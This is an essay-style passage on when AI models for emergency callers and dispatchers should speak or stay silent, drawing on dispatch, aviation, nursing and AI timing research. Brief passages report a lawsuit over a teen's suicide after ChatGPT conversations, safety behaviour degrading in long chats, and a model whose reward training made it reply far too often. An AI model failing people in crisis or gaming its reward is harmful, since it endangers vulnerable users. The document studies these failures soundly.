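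Darata calls repeating a sentence in the same words the most effective way to bring a caller's anxiety down, but cites no test of it. This is a custom, but a plausible one. Someone with little working memory to spare may catch half of the sentence the first time and the rest the second, which works only if the wording stays the same. The advice also varies, since *Responding to Reluctant Callers*, another IAED Journal article, suggests rephrasing when a caller is anxious or uncooperative.

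Both pieces of advice could be right, one for callers who don't respond to an instruction and the other for callers who object to it. If the daughter gives no sign of having heard "roll him flat on his back", the assistant should probably repeat it unchanged. If she answers "I can't, he's stuck behind the table", the assistant should change the instruction, because repeating it would only show her that nobody is listening.

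Dispatchers find it hard to keep repeating an instruction in the same words because people under pressure tend to raise their voices, make demands or fall silent. A machine can replay a sentence exactly, but a language model that writes each reply anew will vary the wording unless the designer prevents it. The designer would do better to store audio of the few instructions worth repeating. The designer should also limit the repeats, since a caller who hears an identical recording five times may think the line is broken.

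### How an intervention can make things worse

Callers often feel that questions are delaying help. *Operators managing callers' sense of urgency*, an analysis of call transcripts, reports that the questioning frequently annoys and angers them. Darata warns dispatchers not to imply that help depends on the answers. In IAED Journal's *Setting the Tone*, a dispatcher recommends telling callers that help is being given while the questions continue. That advice comes from one person's experience, and it doesn't always work. In *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls*, Alfsen, Møller and colleagues (2015) quote a dispatcher who told a woman that the ambulance was already on its way, then asked about the colour of her husband's face. She said she had to go, and hung up. Still, telling callers that help is on its way takes two seconds and answers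 the question most of them care about. An assistant must confirm that the ambulance has left before saying so.

Blame and hostility have the worst documented consequences. Ngo and colleagues describe a Norwegian case in which, over three calls about the same patient, caller and call-taker came to see each other as uncooperative. The call-takers gave no CPR instructions, the ambulance left late, and the patient died. Tracy and Tracy (1998), in *Rudeness at 911*, describe an operator who swore at a woman and hung up on her when she asked the police to return to a friend who had been sexually assaulted. These cases show how hostility can do harm, but not how often it does. An assistant is unlikely to swear, but it could sound accusing if it said "you haven't started compressions yet", when "put your hands on his chest now" gives the same information without the reproach.

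Tone may matter as well as words. *Found in Translation*, a study of police radio recordings, raises the possibility that a dispatcher's inflection affects how officers feel and act when they arrive. It notes that training standards call for a "calm and controlled" voice but don't explain how to produce one. The study sorted existing recordings by tone, so it can't separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the news. For an assistant, the safer choice is a voice that stays level as the danger rises. A synthetic voice that mirrors the user's emotion might seem warm in ordinary conversation, but it could reinforce a frightened person's alarm.

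Alfsen and colleagues listened to 21 cardiac-arrest calls and found that some dispatchers became upset in response to the caller and came close to losing control. Dispatchers had to assess the patient, instruct the caller and reassure the caller all at once. In some of the calls where they missed the arrest, they stopped to calm the caller before going on. The sample is too small to show that the pause caused the miss, but stopping to reassure the caller does delay the next question. Dispatchers can combine reassurance with instruction, as in "You're doing well, keep pushing."

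The case against "calm down" also rests on reasoning and custom, since none of these studies tested the phrase. The daughter can't calm down at will, and the phrase gives her nothing to do with her hands. She may also take it to mean that her reaction is the problem, when she thinks the problem is what is happening to her father. "Put your hand on his chest" avoids these problems.

### When the caller is the one in danger

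A person in a suicidal crisis or a panic attack may have no physical task to carry out, so the assistant has to rely more on conversation to help. The best-known evidence comes from American crisis lines. For *Which Helper Behaviors and Intervention Styles Are Related to Better Short-Term Outcomes in Telephone Crisis Intervention?* (2007), Mishara, Chagnon and colleagues had observers silently monitor 2,611 calls to 14 centres. They analyzed 1,431 crisis calls to see which helper behaviours were associated with improvement by the end of the call.

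Callers did better when helpers showed empathy and respect, were supportive, connected well with them and worked with them on the problem. Active listening, which includes restating what callers have said and naming their feelings, was not linked to better outcomes. This was unexpected because many centres taught it as the core of the job.

Nobody assigned helpers to behave one way or another, so part of the link may run from the caller to the helper, since a caller who is already open to help makes it easier to be warm and to solve problems together. The observers also judged only the call, not the weeks that followed. Even so, the result is a useful warning for designers of language models, which can produce "it sounds like you're feeling overwhelmed" endlessly, whereas asking "is there someone who could come and sit with you tonight?" moves the conversation towards a plan.

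The firm wording that suits CPR instructions works less well for these callers. Crisis negotiators generally try to preserve the person's sense of choice, and someone who feels trapped may take a command as one more loss of control. If the person is in immediate physical danger, though, an instruction such as "step back from the edge" has to come first.

### What AI developers tell their models to do

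Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026), businesses that build on Claude can restrict what Claude discusses, but it should still point users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives more detailed guidance on suicide. It tells the assistant to help the user feel heard, ask open questions, encourage them to seek help and offer crisis contacts. The assistant shouldn't change the subject, leave the conversation or pretend to know what the user is going through.

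Both companies have published measurements, though on models now about a year old. OpenAI (2025), in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Anthropic (2025), in *Protecting the well-being of our users*, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that signalled a risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations.

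The drop in longer conversations matters because people in crisis usually send more than one message. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. That month, two parents sued the company after their 16-year-old died by suicide following months of conversations with ChatGPT.

These scores also measure whether a model followed its developer's own rules, not whether the user was safer afterwards. The rules are open to dispute because experts often disagree about what a good answer is. Clinicians who rated the same responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. A crisis number can be useful to someone who doesn't know where to get help, but it can feel like a dismissal to someone who has already called it.

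The rules work poorly for the daughter in the kitchen. She has already reached the emergency services, so referring her to them would waste time. Sympathy and open questions, which suit a person who needs to talk, would delay the compressions. A developer whose assistant might meet both kinds of user needs a rule for telling them apart. The most useful test is probably whether anyone has to do something physical in the next minute.

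## When should an assistant stay silent?

An assistant may not need to speak even when someone has to act in the next minute. The threshold described earlier already favours silence when a message is unlikely to help. Designers can also list the common cases for silence in advance, though each has exceptions.

The simplest case for silence is when the person is already doing the right thing. If the daughter is pressing hard and fast in the middle of her father's chest, explaining where to put her hands can only distract her. But the assistant needs evidence that the person is doing the right thing. A dispatcher who hasn't mentioned breathing may be about to ask about it or may have forgotten.

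A message can be true and relevant without changing what the listener does next. Suppose a daughter is giving her father chest compressions when the assistant finds a list of his medicines. The list wouldn't change how she does the compressions, so the assistant should send it to the paramedics rather than tell her about it.

Late advice can do harm. A driver who hears "take this exit" while passing it may swerve. The assistant should drop that instruction and give one the driver can still follow, such as "carry on to the next exit".

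While the dispatcher is talking, the assistant should normally wait, because the daughter can't follow two voices at once. It should interrupt only if someone could be hurt before the dispatcher finishes the sentence. For example, if her father is still holding a live cable and she is reaching for him, the assistant should say "don't touch him" immediately.

The assistant may also be too unsure that anything is wrong to speak up. If it hears a thud upstairs and puts the chance of a serious fall at one in 1,000, saying "something may be wrong" would just pass its uncertainty on to someone else. But it can still help when it is unsure only of the cause. If someone has collapsed and has either fainted or had a cardiac arrest, checking their breathing is the right next step in both cases.

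Some comments can wait for a review after the event. If the dispatcher asked two questions in an inefficient order, hearing about it during the call won't recover the lost seconds. Under FAA instructions, air traffic controllers who have guided an aircraft down by radar similarly wait until it is rolling along the runway before giving the pilot the next radio frequency. But someone who will repeat a mistake needs to hear about it immediately, as when the daughter keeps stopping to look at her father's face.

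### The sterile cockpit

Since 1981, a US federal regulation known as the "sterile cockpit" rule has barred airline crews from any activity that could distract them during critical phases of flight. The current text, in eCFR's *Flight crewmember duties* (1981), defines these phases as taxiing, takeoff, landing and all other flying below 10,000 feet except cruise. Banned activities include nonessential conversation, announcements about the sights and eating meals.

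FAA's *Elimination of Duties and Activities of Flight Crewmembers Not Required* (1981), the notice that introduced the rule, cites 475 incident reports in which distraction apparently led to an error. It also gives two accidents as examples of lapses in cockpit discipline. In the first, in 1974, an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed short of the runway in fog at Charlotte, North Carolina, killing 72 people. Investigators blamed the crew's lack of altitude awareness, which they attributed to poor cockpit discipline, according to US Deadly Events' *Eastern Airlines Flight 212 Approach Crash in Fog, Charlotte, NC*. The second, a 1978 mid-air collision near San Diego, is weaker support for the rule because investigators said the crew's conversation hadn't caused it, though the conversation showed the danger of chatting during a descent.

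Breaking the rule can have serious results. *The Sterile Cockpit* (Sumwalt, 1993) reviewed 63 incident reports involving breaches. In 48% of them the aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude, and in 8% it took off or landed without clearance. Pilots are more likely to report a breach that went wrong, so these figures can't show how dangerous a typical breach is or how many accidents the rule has prevented.

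The sterile cockpit rule permits talk about safety, but crew members have to decide what counts. Before the FAA adopted the rule, one commenter warned that it would discourage communication between the cockpit and the cabin. The FAA replied that the restricted periods were too short to matter much. Chute and Wiener (1996), in *Cockpit/Cabin Communication*, found that the rule had confused many flight attendants. On one flight to Orlando, severe turbulence injured both attendants and several passengers, but the attendants didn't tell the pilots until the aircraft had parked, because they thought the cockpit was sterile. In 1995, cabin crew on a flight to Frankfurt realized that the plane was about to land at the wrong airport. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the rule made them reluctant to contact the pilots, who landed in Brussels.

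People also stay silent for reasons that have little to do with the rule. In 1989, an Air Ontario jet took off from Dryden, Canada, with ice on its wings and crashed, killing 24 people. A flight attendant had seen wet snow building up on the wings but said nothing, because pilots had shown little interest in her safety concerns before and she trusted them to know. An off-duty airline pilot on board was also worried but didn't want to intrude on another pilot's authority. The Independent quotes a cabin crew member from another flight who saw snow on the wings and also assumed the pilots knew. An assistant that stays silent because the dispatcher has probably noticed would make the same mistake.

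The FAA's *Communication and Coordination Between Flightcrew Members and Flight Attendants* (2020) later listed what flight attendants should still report: fire, smoke, medical emergencies, security threats, passengers out of their seats for takeoff or landing, and unusual noises or smells. An assistant's rule for silence needs a similar list of exceptions. Chute and Wiener go further and argue that attendants shouldn't have to spend time deciding whether their information is critical. That makes sense for people who call the cockpit a few times per flight, but an assistant notices far more and would overwhelm the dispatcher if it passed everything on.

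### Vests and quiet zones in hospitals

Some hospitals have copied the sterile cockpit to protect nurses who are giving out medicines. They mark out quiet zones or give nurses vests that say "do not interrupt". *Reducing interruptions during medication prescribing, preparation and administration* (McMullan, Raban and Westbrook, 2021) reviewed 28 studies of such measures. Five included quiet zones, mostly combined with vests or signs. All five found fewer interruptions, and the drop was statistically significant in three. Only one of the five tested whether the error rate had changed, and it found no change. None had a control group, so other changes on the wards could explain the drop in interruptions.

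Vests have been tested more rigorously. In *Effectiveness of a ‘Do not interrupt’ bundled intervention to reduce interruptions*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues randomly assigned eight wards in Adelaide to continue as usual or to use vests along with staff training, patient information and reminders. In *Effectiveness of a ‘do not interrupt’ vest intervention to reduce medication errors*, Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues (2021) ran a larger trial of vests and posters in 29 French hospital units. The most impressive results come from a Dutch study of three wards, but it had no control group. Eze, Marufu and colleagues (2025) include it in their review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*.

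| Study | Interruptions | Medication errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch wards, before and after vests | Fell by 75% | Fell by 66% |
| Adelaide, wards with vests | From 50 to 34 per 100 doses | Not measured |
| Adelaide, other wards | From 51 to 53 per 100 doses | Not measured |
| France, units with vests | From 13% to 15% of doses | From 4.9% to 7.1% of doses |
| France, other units | From 24% to 21% of doses | From 6.4% to 6.2% of doses |

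The Adelaide figures include only interruptions unrelated to the medicines. In the French trial, the vests had no statistically significant effect on interruptions or errors. Berdot and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 45% drop in errors, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. They also didn't count doses given at the wrong time or failures to check the patient's identity, which were among the most common errors in the Dutch study. That may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies, but the Dutch study's lack of a control group probably explains more.

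Vests can reduce interruptions, but the evidence that they prevent errors is weak. They also depend on nurses being willing to wear them. Nurses in Adelaide found the vests hot and cumbersome, and only 48% of those who answered a survey wanted them to become hospital policy. Adherence was 4.8% in the newborn units studied in *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates*.

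A "do not interrupt" vest also deters useful interruptions. Berdot and colleagues cite a study in which patients said the vests discouraged them from telling nurses about something urgent. In Adelaide, about 12% of interruptions had been about the medicine the nurse was giving, and some of those could have caught a mistake. An assistant can do better because it can consider what a message is about. It could hold back a question about visiting hours but still tell the nurse that the patient is allergic to the drug.

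### What a listener may take silence to mean

An assistant that says nothing still affects what people do. If the daughter is pressing too slowly and the assistant doesn't correct her, she may think she is doing it right, that the line has gone dead, or that her father is out of danger, just as a pilot might think a stall is over when the warning stops. Many of the untrained helpers described earlier stopped pressing whenever the dispatcher paused.

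Pilots face the same uncertainty when the radio goes quiet. After repeated equipment failures in the airspace around Newark in 2025, one pilot complained that the procedures for lost communications don't specify how long a silence has to last before they apply. In a report in ASRS's *ATC Communication Failure Procedures* (2025), the pilot asks whether it should be one minute, 90 seconds or five minutes. *The problem with lost com procedures*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, makes the same complaint.

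When a controller uses radar to talk a pilot down through cloud, the two agree beforehand on what silence means. Under the FAA's *Radar Approaches- Terminal*, the controller tells the pilot to assume the radio has failed after five seconds of silence on the final part of a precision approach, or 15 seconds on a less precise one, and explains what to do next. Even trained pilots can mix up the two limits, and the U.S. Navy's *T-45C TS & ADV BIFP-08* lists this as a common error. A caller therefore needs a single rule with no times to remember, such as "If I go quiet, keep pushing."

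If the assistant has to pause for longer, it can give the reason. "I'm listening to his breathing" takes less than two seconds to say and shows that the assistant hasn't finished. The assistant can also briefly signal that it is still there, with "still with you" or a soft click, which must not sound like an alert.

A sign like this is only useful if it comes from the part of the system that is listening. In the earlier design, a simple program on the phone keeps counting while the language model works. The count would continue after the connection failed, and the daughter would reasonably think that someone was still following the call. The phone should detect the failure and say "I've lost the connection. Keep pushing."

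Showing "No cardiac arrest detected" on a dispatcher's screen could make the dispatcher less likely to ask about breathing, and the Copenhagen model missed 15% of arrests. "Listening" is a better label because it doesn't imply that the assistant has ruled out an arrest. If the assistant can't hear the patient, the screen should show that.

### When nobody responds

A person who doesn't answer a message may not have heard it, may be busy carrying it out, may think it's wrong, or may be unable to speak. Benton Institute's *What Happens When a 911 Emergency Call Goes Silent?* notes that an open line with nobody talking can mean a prank, an accidental call or real danger.

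Air traffic controllers have a way to narrow this down. If a pilot doesn't answer, FAA procedures tell the controller to ask for a reply that doesn't need a voice, such as a change to the code that the aircraft sends to radar. A pilot whose microphone has failed can still do that. An assistant could similarly say "tap the phone if you can hear me". When it knows more, it has five options:

| Option | For | Against |
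| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | The person may already be doing it | If they didn't hear, the delay does harm |
| Repeat | They may have caught only half of it | It annoys someone who heard and disagrees |
| Reword | It can clear up a misunderstanding or answer an objection | It can sound like a second, different instruction |
| Address someone else | Another person may be calmer, or have the authority to act | Explaining takes time, and each may leave the job to the other |
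| Stop | The person may know something the assistant doesn't | If the assistant is right, the danger remains |

Chute and Wiener's cases suggest that repetition rarely changes the mind of someone who disagrees. On a snowy day in Denver, flight attendants asked a captain four times to have the wings de-iced, and he refused each time. He agreed only after they had walked off the aircraft. Another attendant went to the cockpit four times about a piece of wing that was coming loose. The pilots didn't believe her until they inspected the wing after landing, and the airline then grounded the plane. Both stories come from people who turned out to be right, though, and attendants who persisted and were wrong are less likely to report it.

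Rewording helps when the first version was unclear. After an engine failure on a United Airlines flight in 1989, an attendant told the crew about damage to the "back wing". The second officer went to look at the wing, but the damage was to the tail.

For the daughter, the assistant could reasonably wait a few seconds, repeat the instruction once, and then ask "Is your hand on his chest?" If she doesn't answer, it should alert the dispatcher or speak to anyone else it can hear in the room. A dispatcher who dismisses an alert has at least seen it, so the assistant should send a second one only if it has new evidence, such as hearing "He has stopped breathing." A slightly higher probability isn't enough reason to alert the dispatcher again.

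When the assistant gives up on a message, it should stay on the call and keep listening, because someone who refuses an instruction now may ask for help a minute later.

### Who gets the blame

People send too few messages when they are blamed mostly for needless ones. Chute and Wiener point out that a flight attendant who disturbs the pilots needlessly risks a rebuke or disciplinary action, while the regulations contain nothing specific about one who decides not to call. Flight attendants therefore have a reason to stay silent when in doubt.

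A company that makes an assistant for emergency dispatchers probably has an incentive to make it speak more often than it should. If the assistant stays silent and a patient dies, the family can point to the moment on the recording when it should have spoken. The harm from needless alerts is spread over thousands of calls, a few seconds at a time. If a dispatcher later ignores a correct alert because so many earlier ones were wrong, people will probably blame the dispatcher.

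In the earlier example, a missed cardiac arrest did 100 units of harm and a needless instruction did 5, so the assistant should speak when the probability of cardiac arrest is above about 5%. Suppose the company is blamed for all of the harm from a missed arrest but only a tenth of the harm from a needless instruction. Its own threshold is then 0.5/100.5, or about 0.5%, and near that level it would accept about 200 needless instructions for each correct one.

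This argument rests on incentives, and nobody has measured the effect for emergency assistants. Companies also have some reason to limit alerts, because customers may switch off an assistant that talks too much, and a specific instruction that injures someone could bring the company just as much blame. Companies are therefore probably most tempted to add vague alerts such as "check the patient", which protect them without committing them to anything.

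Even if the assistant is right to stay silent whenever the chance of a cardiac arrest is 1%, about one in 100 of those silences will be a missed arrest. A company that expects blame for each one will lower the alert threshold until the assistant hardly ever stays silent. A dispatch service can counter this by holding the company to a limit on needless alerts as well as missed emergencies. It should also have the assistant record why it stayed silent, so reviewers can judge the decision by the information it had at the time.

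## How can assistants be trained to choose the right moment?

Developers train most chat models on messages that are always paired with replies, so the models never learn that saying nothing can be right. They also cannot speak unprompted. Yang (2026) points out in *Proactive AI* that a chat system loses its trigger to speak once the user stops sending messages. If the daughter puts the phone on the floor and starts pressing on her father's stomach instead of his chest, such a system does nothing, because nobody has sent it a message. If its designers make it treat every sound as a message, it will also answer her sobs and the dispatcher's questions.

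The simplest approach is to give the model a turn every few seconds, with the option to stay silent. *MMDuet2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a video model that outputs either a reply or "NO REPLY" after every one or two frames.

A message can also go out of date while it waits. In Yang's example, an assistant plans to wish a user luck on the morning of an interview, and still does so after the user has said the interview is off. Yang proposes checking every waiting message against the latest events before sending it. On an emergency call, a message can go out of date within seconds, for example if the assistant is about to say "Put your other hand on top" and the father opens his eyes.

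### A timing model beside the response model

An assistant has to decide whether to speak far more often than a large model can write a sentence, which may take a second or more. The usual solution is to use a timing model that only decides whether to speak and a second model that writes the message.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, built ProAgent, a system with separate models for timing and response. In their tests, it took in new observations five times a second, and the timing model output either "respond" or "stay silent". The response model receives the same observations even while the assistant is silent, so it already has the context when it gets the signal to speak. The timing model also takes into account whether an intervention is already under way. If one is, "respond" means continue it and "stay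 silent" means let it end. Otherwise, the assistant might start a new warning at every update while the danger was still visible.

The researchers trained the timing model on 20,258 videos. They based the labels on each whole video, including how it ended, but for each decision they gave the model only what had happened up to that point. They left out stretches where they couldn't tell whether silence was right.

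ProAgent was then tested in two conditions, one where it had information on what to watch for and one where it had only its general responsibilities. The F1 score combines the share of needed moments when a system replied with the share of its replies that came at a needed moment. A perfect score is 100%.

| System | F1, knows what to watch for | Needless replies per minute | F1, knows only its role | Needless replies per minute |
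| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 36% | 2.05 | 28% | 1.53 |
| LiveStar, a video assistant | 34% | 9.71 | 32% | 7.65 |
| Dispider, a video assistant | 10% | 0.90 | 1% | 0.05 |
| ProAgent, timing model untrained | 30% | 0.70 | 29% | 0.62 |
| ProAgent | 42% | 0.04 | 33% | 0.18 |

The two versions of ProAgent used the same response model, so the difference between them comes from the timing model. The comparison with Claude is harder to interpret, because the general-purpose models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took about 15 to 20 seconds to show their first words, partly due to the network, while ProAgent took about one second. Some of their replies may have reflected good decisions but arrived too late.

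ProAgent did worse when it had to work out for itself what to watch for. A designer can tell an assistant to watch for cardiac arrest, but may not think of a live cable on the kitchen floor. Even when told what to watch for, ProAgent gave the complete expected answer in time in only about 14% of cases. Yang and colleagues also tried it on a small robot in 60 scenes. In the 20 that called for a warning, its timing was off by 1.3 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 for the best general-purpose model. They acknowledge that a timely reply to a recorded video doesn't show that the reply would have helped anyone.

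### Written conditions for speaking

In *FLUID*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for timing instead of training a model to learn it. They began with recordings of instructors who watched through a camera and talked someone through a hands-on task, such as following a recipe.

The recordings show why a simple rule such as "give the next instruction when a step is finished" doesn't work. When people had read the recipe beforehand, only 13% of finished steps led to an instruction or comment they needed, and 70% led to no comment at all. When people relied on the instructor for each step, 66% of finished steps led to an instruction or comment they needed. The daughter is more like the people who relied on the instructor, while a paramedic is more like those who had read the recipe.

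In the FLUID assistant, a general-purpose model describes what the person is doing in the video. The system then checks those descriptions against a fixed set of conditions to determine whether to send a message.

| Type of message | When the condition opens | A possible equivalent during CPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correction | Successive judgements agree that the person is making a mistake that matters | Her hands are on his stomach |
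| Coaching | The person starts an action that needs a certain amount or manner, and no mistake is outstanding | She starts to press and needs to hear "push hard" |
| Hand-off | A step is reliably complete, and nobody has given or started the next one | He is flat on his back and she is waiting |
| Help when stuck | Signs that the person is stuck persist | She has stopped moving and says nothing |

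An open condition creates only a candidate message. Suppose the daughter's hands are too low. The assistant prepares a correction only after it judges them too low twice in a row. If she starts to ask a question, it holds the correction until she finishes. If she moves her hands up in the meantime, it drops the correction. Otherwise, it speaks. It then records what it said so that the same evidence doesn't prompt the same message again during that step.

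These rules suit cooking better than some emergencies. Waiting for a second judgement is sensible when a hand is misplaced, but could be fatal if the user is reaching for a live cable. The ban on repeating a message would also be too strict for someone who missed it the first time.

To see what the conditions achieved, Zhao and colleagues replaced them with a direct question to the model, every two seconds, about whether to speak. These are the results for unprompted messages in the recipe recordings, except that the last row covers everything the assistant said:

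| | With the conditions | Asked every two seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages per minute | 1.3 | 14.8 |
| Needed help given in time, from 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Messages that were useful and on time | 7% | 2% |
| Messages that repeated an earlier one word for word | 10% | 62% |
| Share of the person's speaking time that the assistant talked over | 21% | 75% |

The talkative version gave more of the needed help, but only by speaking eleven times as often. Both scores are very low. The human instructors scored 0.92 for needed help, but that score is inflated because the researchers took their list of needed interventions from what those same instructors said.

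Another test helps separate bad timing from bad advice. The researchers made Google's Gemini speak at the right moments and kept it silent otherwise. Its score for unprompted help rose from 0.06 to 0.26, and to 0.35 when they also described what it should have noticed. Timing was a large part of the problem, but most of the help was still missing, wrong or late even when the model was told when to speak and given the relevant facts.

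### One network for both jobs

Deciding when to speak separately from what to say has a drawback, because whether a moment is worth interrupting depends on what the assistant has to say. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) therefore uses one small network for both decisions. The assistant follows a conversation and occasionally offers a hint of one to three words, such as a name the user is trying to remember. Only 12% of the pauses in the test conversations needed a hint.

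The network has 16 layers of processing. It decides whether to speak after the sixth or the tenth, and at most pauses it stops there. When the answer is yes, the same calculation continues through the remaining layers and produces the hint. Talukder and Haque compared the version that decides at the sixth layer with two ordinary pairs of models:

| | Needed hints it got exactly right | Share of its hints that were exactly right | Time for all 28,058 pauses |
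| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network | 29% | 27% | 0.7 hours |
| Two small models | 26% | 24% | 1.3 hours |
| Small timing model, larger hint model | 25% | 23% | 2.6 hours |

People who rated the hints disagreed with part of this ranking. They rated the single network about the same as the two small models, but 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale than the pair with the larger hint model. Most of the ratings came from one person. Exact match is also a harsh test because it counts a good synonym as wrong.

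A single network's weaker wording would matter less for emergency instructions if the dispatch service had set the wording in advance. A separate timing model still has a practical advantage, since engineers can retrain it without changing what the assistant says.

In the same study, a trained timing model scored 0.80 on F1, where 1 is perfect, while a general-purpose language model given only instructions to judge each pause scored at most 0.19. But a language model had written the conversations and decided where hints belonged, so the trained model may mostly have learned to predict where that language model would place them. On recordings of real meetings, a trained timing model did about as well as a baseline that used only observable facts about the conversation.

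### Rationing help

None of these systems plans for how advice given now will affect the way someone listens later. The earlier calculation added an assumed penalty to each false alert for this later effect. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) instead derives the penalty from a model of how people stop paying attention.

The study's imaginary person makes a series of decisions, some familiar and some not, with an assistant whose advice is always right. Engagement is the probability that the person follows the advice. It falls by 30% each time the advice proves unnecessary, and rises by 30% of the gap between its current level and full engagement each time the person needed the advice or went wrong without it.

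After three needless tips, someone who began fully engaged has a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of following the next one. Suppose the next decision is unfamiliar and they would get it right 30% of the time on their own. With advice, their chance of getting it right is now 54%. It would have been 100% if the assistant had saved its advice for this decision.

The assistant can't observe the person's engagement, so it estimates engagement from their past decisions and plans several steps ahead. In a simulation of 100 decisions, the person was right 91% of the time with this planning assistant, 85% with one that always advised and 77% with none. The advantage was smaller in the wider set of simulations, where the same settings gave 87% with planning and 84% with constant advice. When people got even familiar decisions wrong a fifth of the time or more, the best plan was to advise every time. Limiting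 advice therefore helps only when there are decisions that people almost never get wrong. Steyvers and Mayer haven't yet tested any of this on real people.

If the model is roughly right, rationing interventions suits the dispatcher, who handles most calls well, but would do little for the daughter, because everything she has to do is new to her. Rationing also raises an ethical problem, because an assistant that maximizes correct decisions over a year might stay silent on one doubtful call to keep the dispatcher attentive for later ones. A dispatch service could reasonably allow that silence for advice about the order of questions but forbid it for a suspected cardiac arrest.

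### Copying experts

A timing model needs data on which moments were right, and the obvious source is people who are good at the job. *Computational Teaching for Driving via Multi-Task Imitation Learning* (2024) describes a model that imitated driving instructors and gave spoken cues on a track. Drivers it coached improved their lap times faster than uncoached drivers in the first few trials but were only slightly ahead by the end. Recordings of coaching are often scarce, so *Spatio-Temporal Retrieval-based Priors for Adaptive Computational Teaching in Driving* (2026) makes better use of them by having the model look up similar past moments.

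An assistant that should usually stay quiet can learn to speak too rarely if it is trained only to imitate examples. This happened with Wang and colleagues' video model, probably because most of the examples were silences. The model also spoke several seconds late. The researchers had placed each example reply at the end of its scene, to avoid teaching the model to describe things before they happened.

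A model trained on dispatchers' recordings would probably learn a similar delay. If it perfectly copied the dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial, it would often give CPR instructions late or not at all. It might also learn to stay silent at the wrong times, since a dispatcher may be quiet because they are typing an address. These are inferences from how imitation works, since the systems above learned from videos, coaching and everyday conversations rather than emergency calls.

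Recordings also can't show how late an instruction could have come and still helped. In one of the FLUID recordings, a person picks up a fork when they need a knife. The mistake becomes clear after 1.6 seconds, and the instructor speaks half a second later. Two seconds after that, the person reaches for the knife, and the annotators mark this as the end of the useful period. But the person reaches for the knife because the instructor spoke, so the useful period might have been longer if the instructor had waited.

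### Asking users

Another option is to ask people whether the assistant spoke at a good moment. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) built an assistant called SpotMe and tried it with 16 people exploring a website of data on fatal police encounters. SpotMe watched the screen and listened to them think aloud, then chose to stay silent, ask whether they wanted help, or help directly. Thirteen of the 16 rated its timing 5 or higher on a seven-point scale, and the average rating was 5.6.

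Participants differed more in the interviews about SpotMe's timing. One felt "pressure" when it spoke while they were still forming a thought, another said it was "a step ahead of me", and a third wanted it to think further ahead. Training a model on the average rating would reward this timing overall and might never teach the model which people it had rushed. Some participants also mistook its silence for a delay until they could see a log of its decisions not to speak. A caller wouldn't have time to read such a log.

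People's ratings of an assistant can also differ from its results. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) cites a study in which a programming assistant made people more productive when it chose when to speak, but people preferred it only if it spaced out and limited its interruptions. Asking the people involved is probably still better than asking outsiders, and *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) takes this approach for group chats, allowing for several acceptable moments.

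Training on ratings of emergency calls is likely to make an assistant's messages longer, gentler and later, though this too is an argument that no study has settled. A calm rater reading a transcript has time for a sympathetic opening and may find "Push down hard" rude. The daughter might rate the call by whether her father lived, which depends mostly on things other than timing. Callers who hung up or never followed an instruction may not answer the survey, so the model would get the least feedback on the worst calls.

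### Simulated callers

Simulated users cost little, and an assistant can make mistakes with them without hurting anyone. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on simulated users with varied routines and preferences, then let it adapt to each real user's feedback. In a study with 34 people, satisfaction and trust grew over several sessions, but an emergency caller is unlikely to have that many.

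Emergency services already train staff with simulated callers. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (2026) describes a working system in which trainees speak to simulated callers by telephone. The system covers 57 types of incident, including cardiac arrest, and can vary the caller's age, emotional state and fluency. It also checks automatically whether the trainee follows the protocol, and an assistant in training could be checked in the same way.

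Language models that play the user are easier to talk to than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated and real customers. Only 1% of one widely used model's turns were short, compared with 29% of people's turns, and 49% of the model's turns were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Systems tested on simulated users can therefore look more capable than they are. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also describes role-playing models as predictable and cooperative, and studies how the choice of simulator affects the assistant trained with it.

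Simulated emergencies are often based on little real material. *DispatchMAS* (2025) modeled its callers' speech on five real 911 transcripts. *VicSim* (2025) used text reports, which tend to concern less urgent incidents than voice calls do.

An assistant that practised on such callers would probably learn to expect people to answer in full sentences and do what they say they will. It might then wait for an answer that a frightened caller never gives. Hsu and colleagues' simulated pilots, described earlier, had reaction delays, and those delays determined whether the assistant succeeded. Nobody has measured how closely any of these simulated people match a caller beside a dying relative.

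### Rewarding results

Survival is a poor training signal, although ideally an assistant would be rewarded for what happens to the patient. If better timing raised survival from 10% to 11%, reliably detecting the improvement would require data from about 15,000 cardiac arrests with each version of the assistant. Collecting that data would take roughly 60 years at the Copenhagen trial's rate. A model trained on survival might also learn to favor young patients and fast ambulances, which the assistant can't control.

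Compression quality is a more practical measure. *TibetCPR* (2026) notes that manikins with sensors can measure depth and rhythm, so the assistant could get a result within seconds instead of weeks. But training on manikins would also teach the assistant something false, because a manikin never gasps, vomits or wakes up, and the volunteer isn't afraid of hurting it.

Even with a good measure of results, a small mistake in the reward can ruin the timing. Wang and colleagues first trained their model on examples, then rewarded it for correct and early replies. This made it reply sooner and more readily, but Liang, Homsi and Datta (2026) found in *SHUSH* that it then replied too often. On one set of videos, it gave 6,961 replies for 1,723 moments that needed one.

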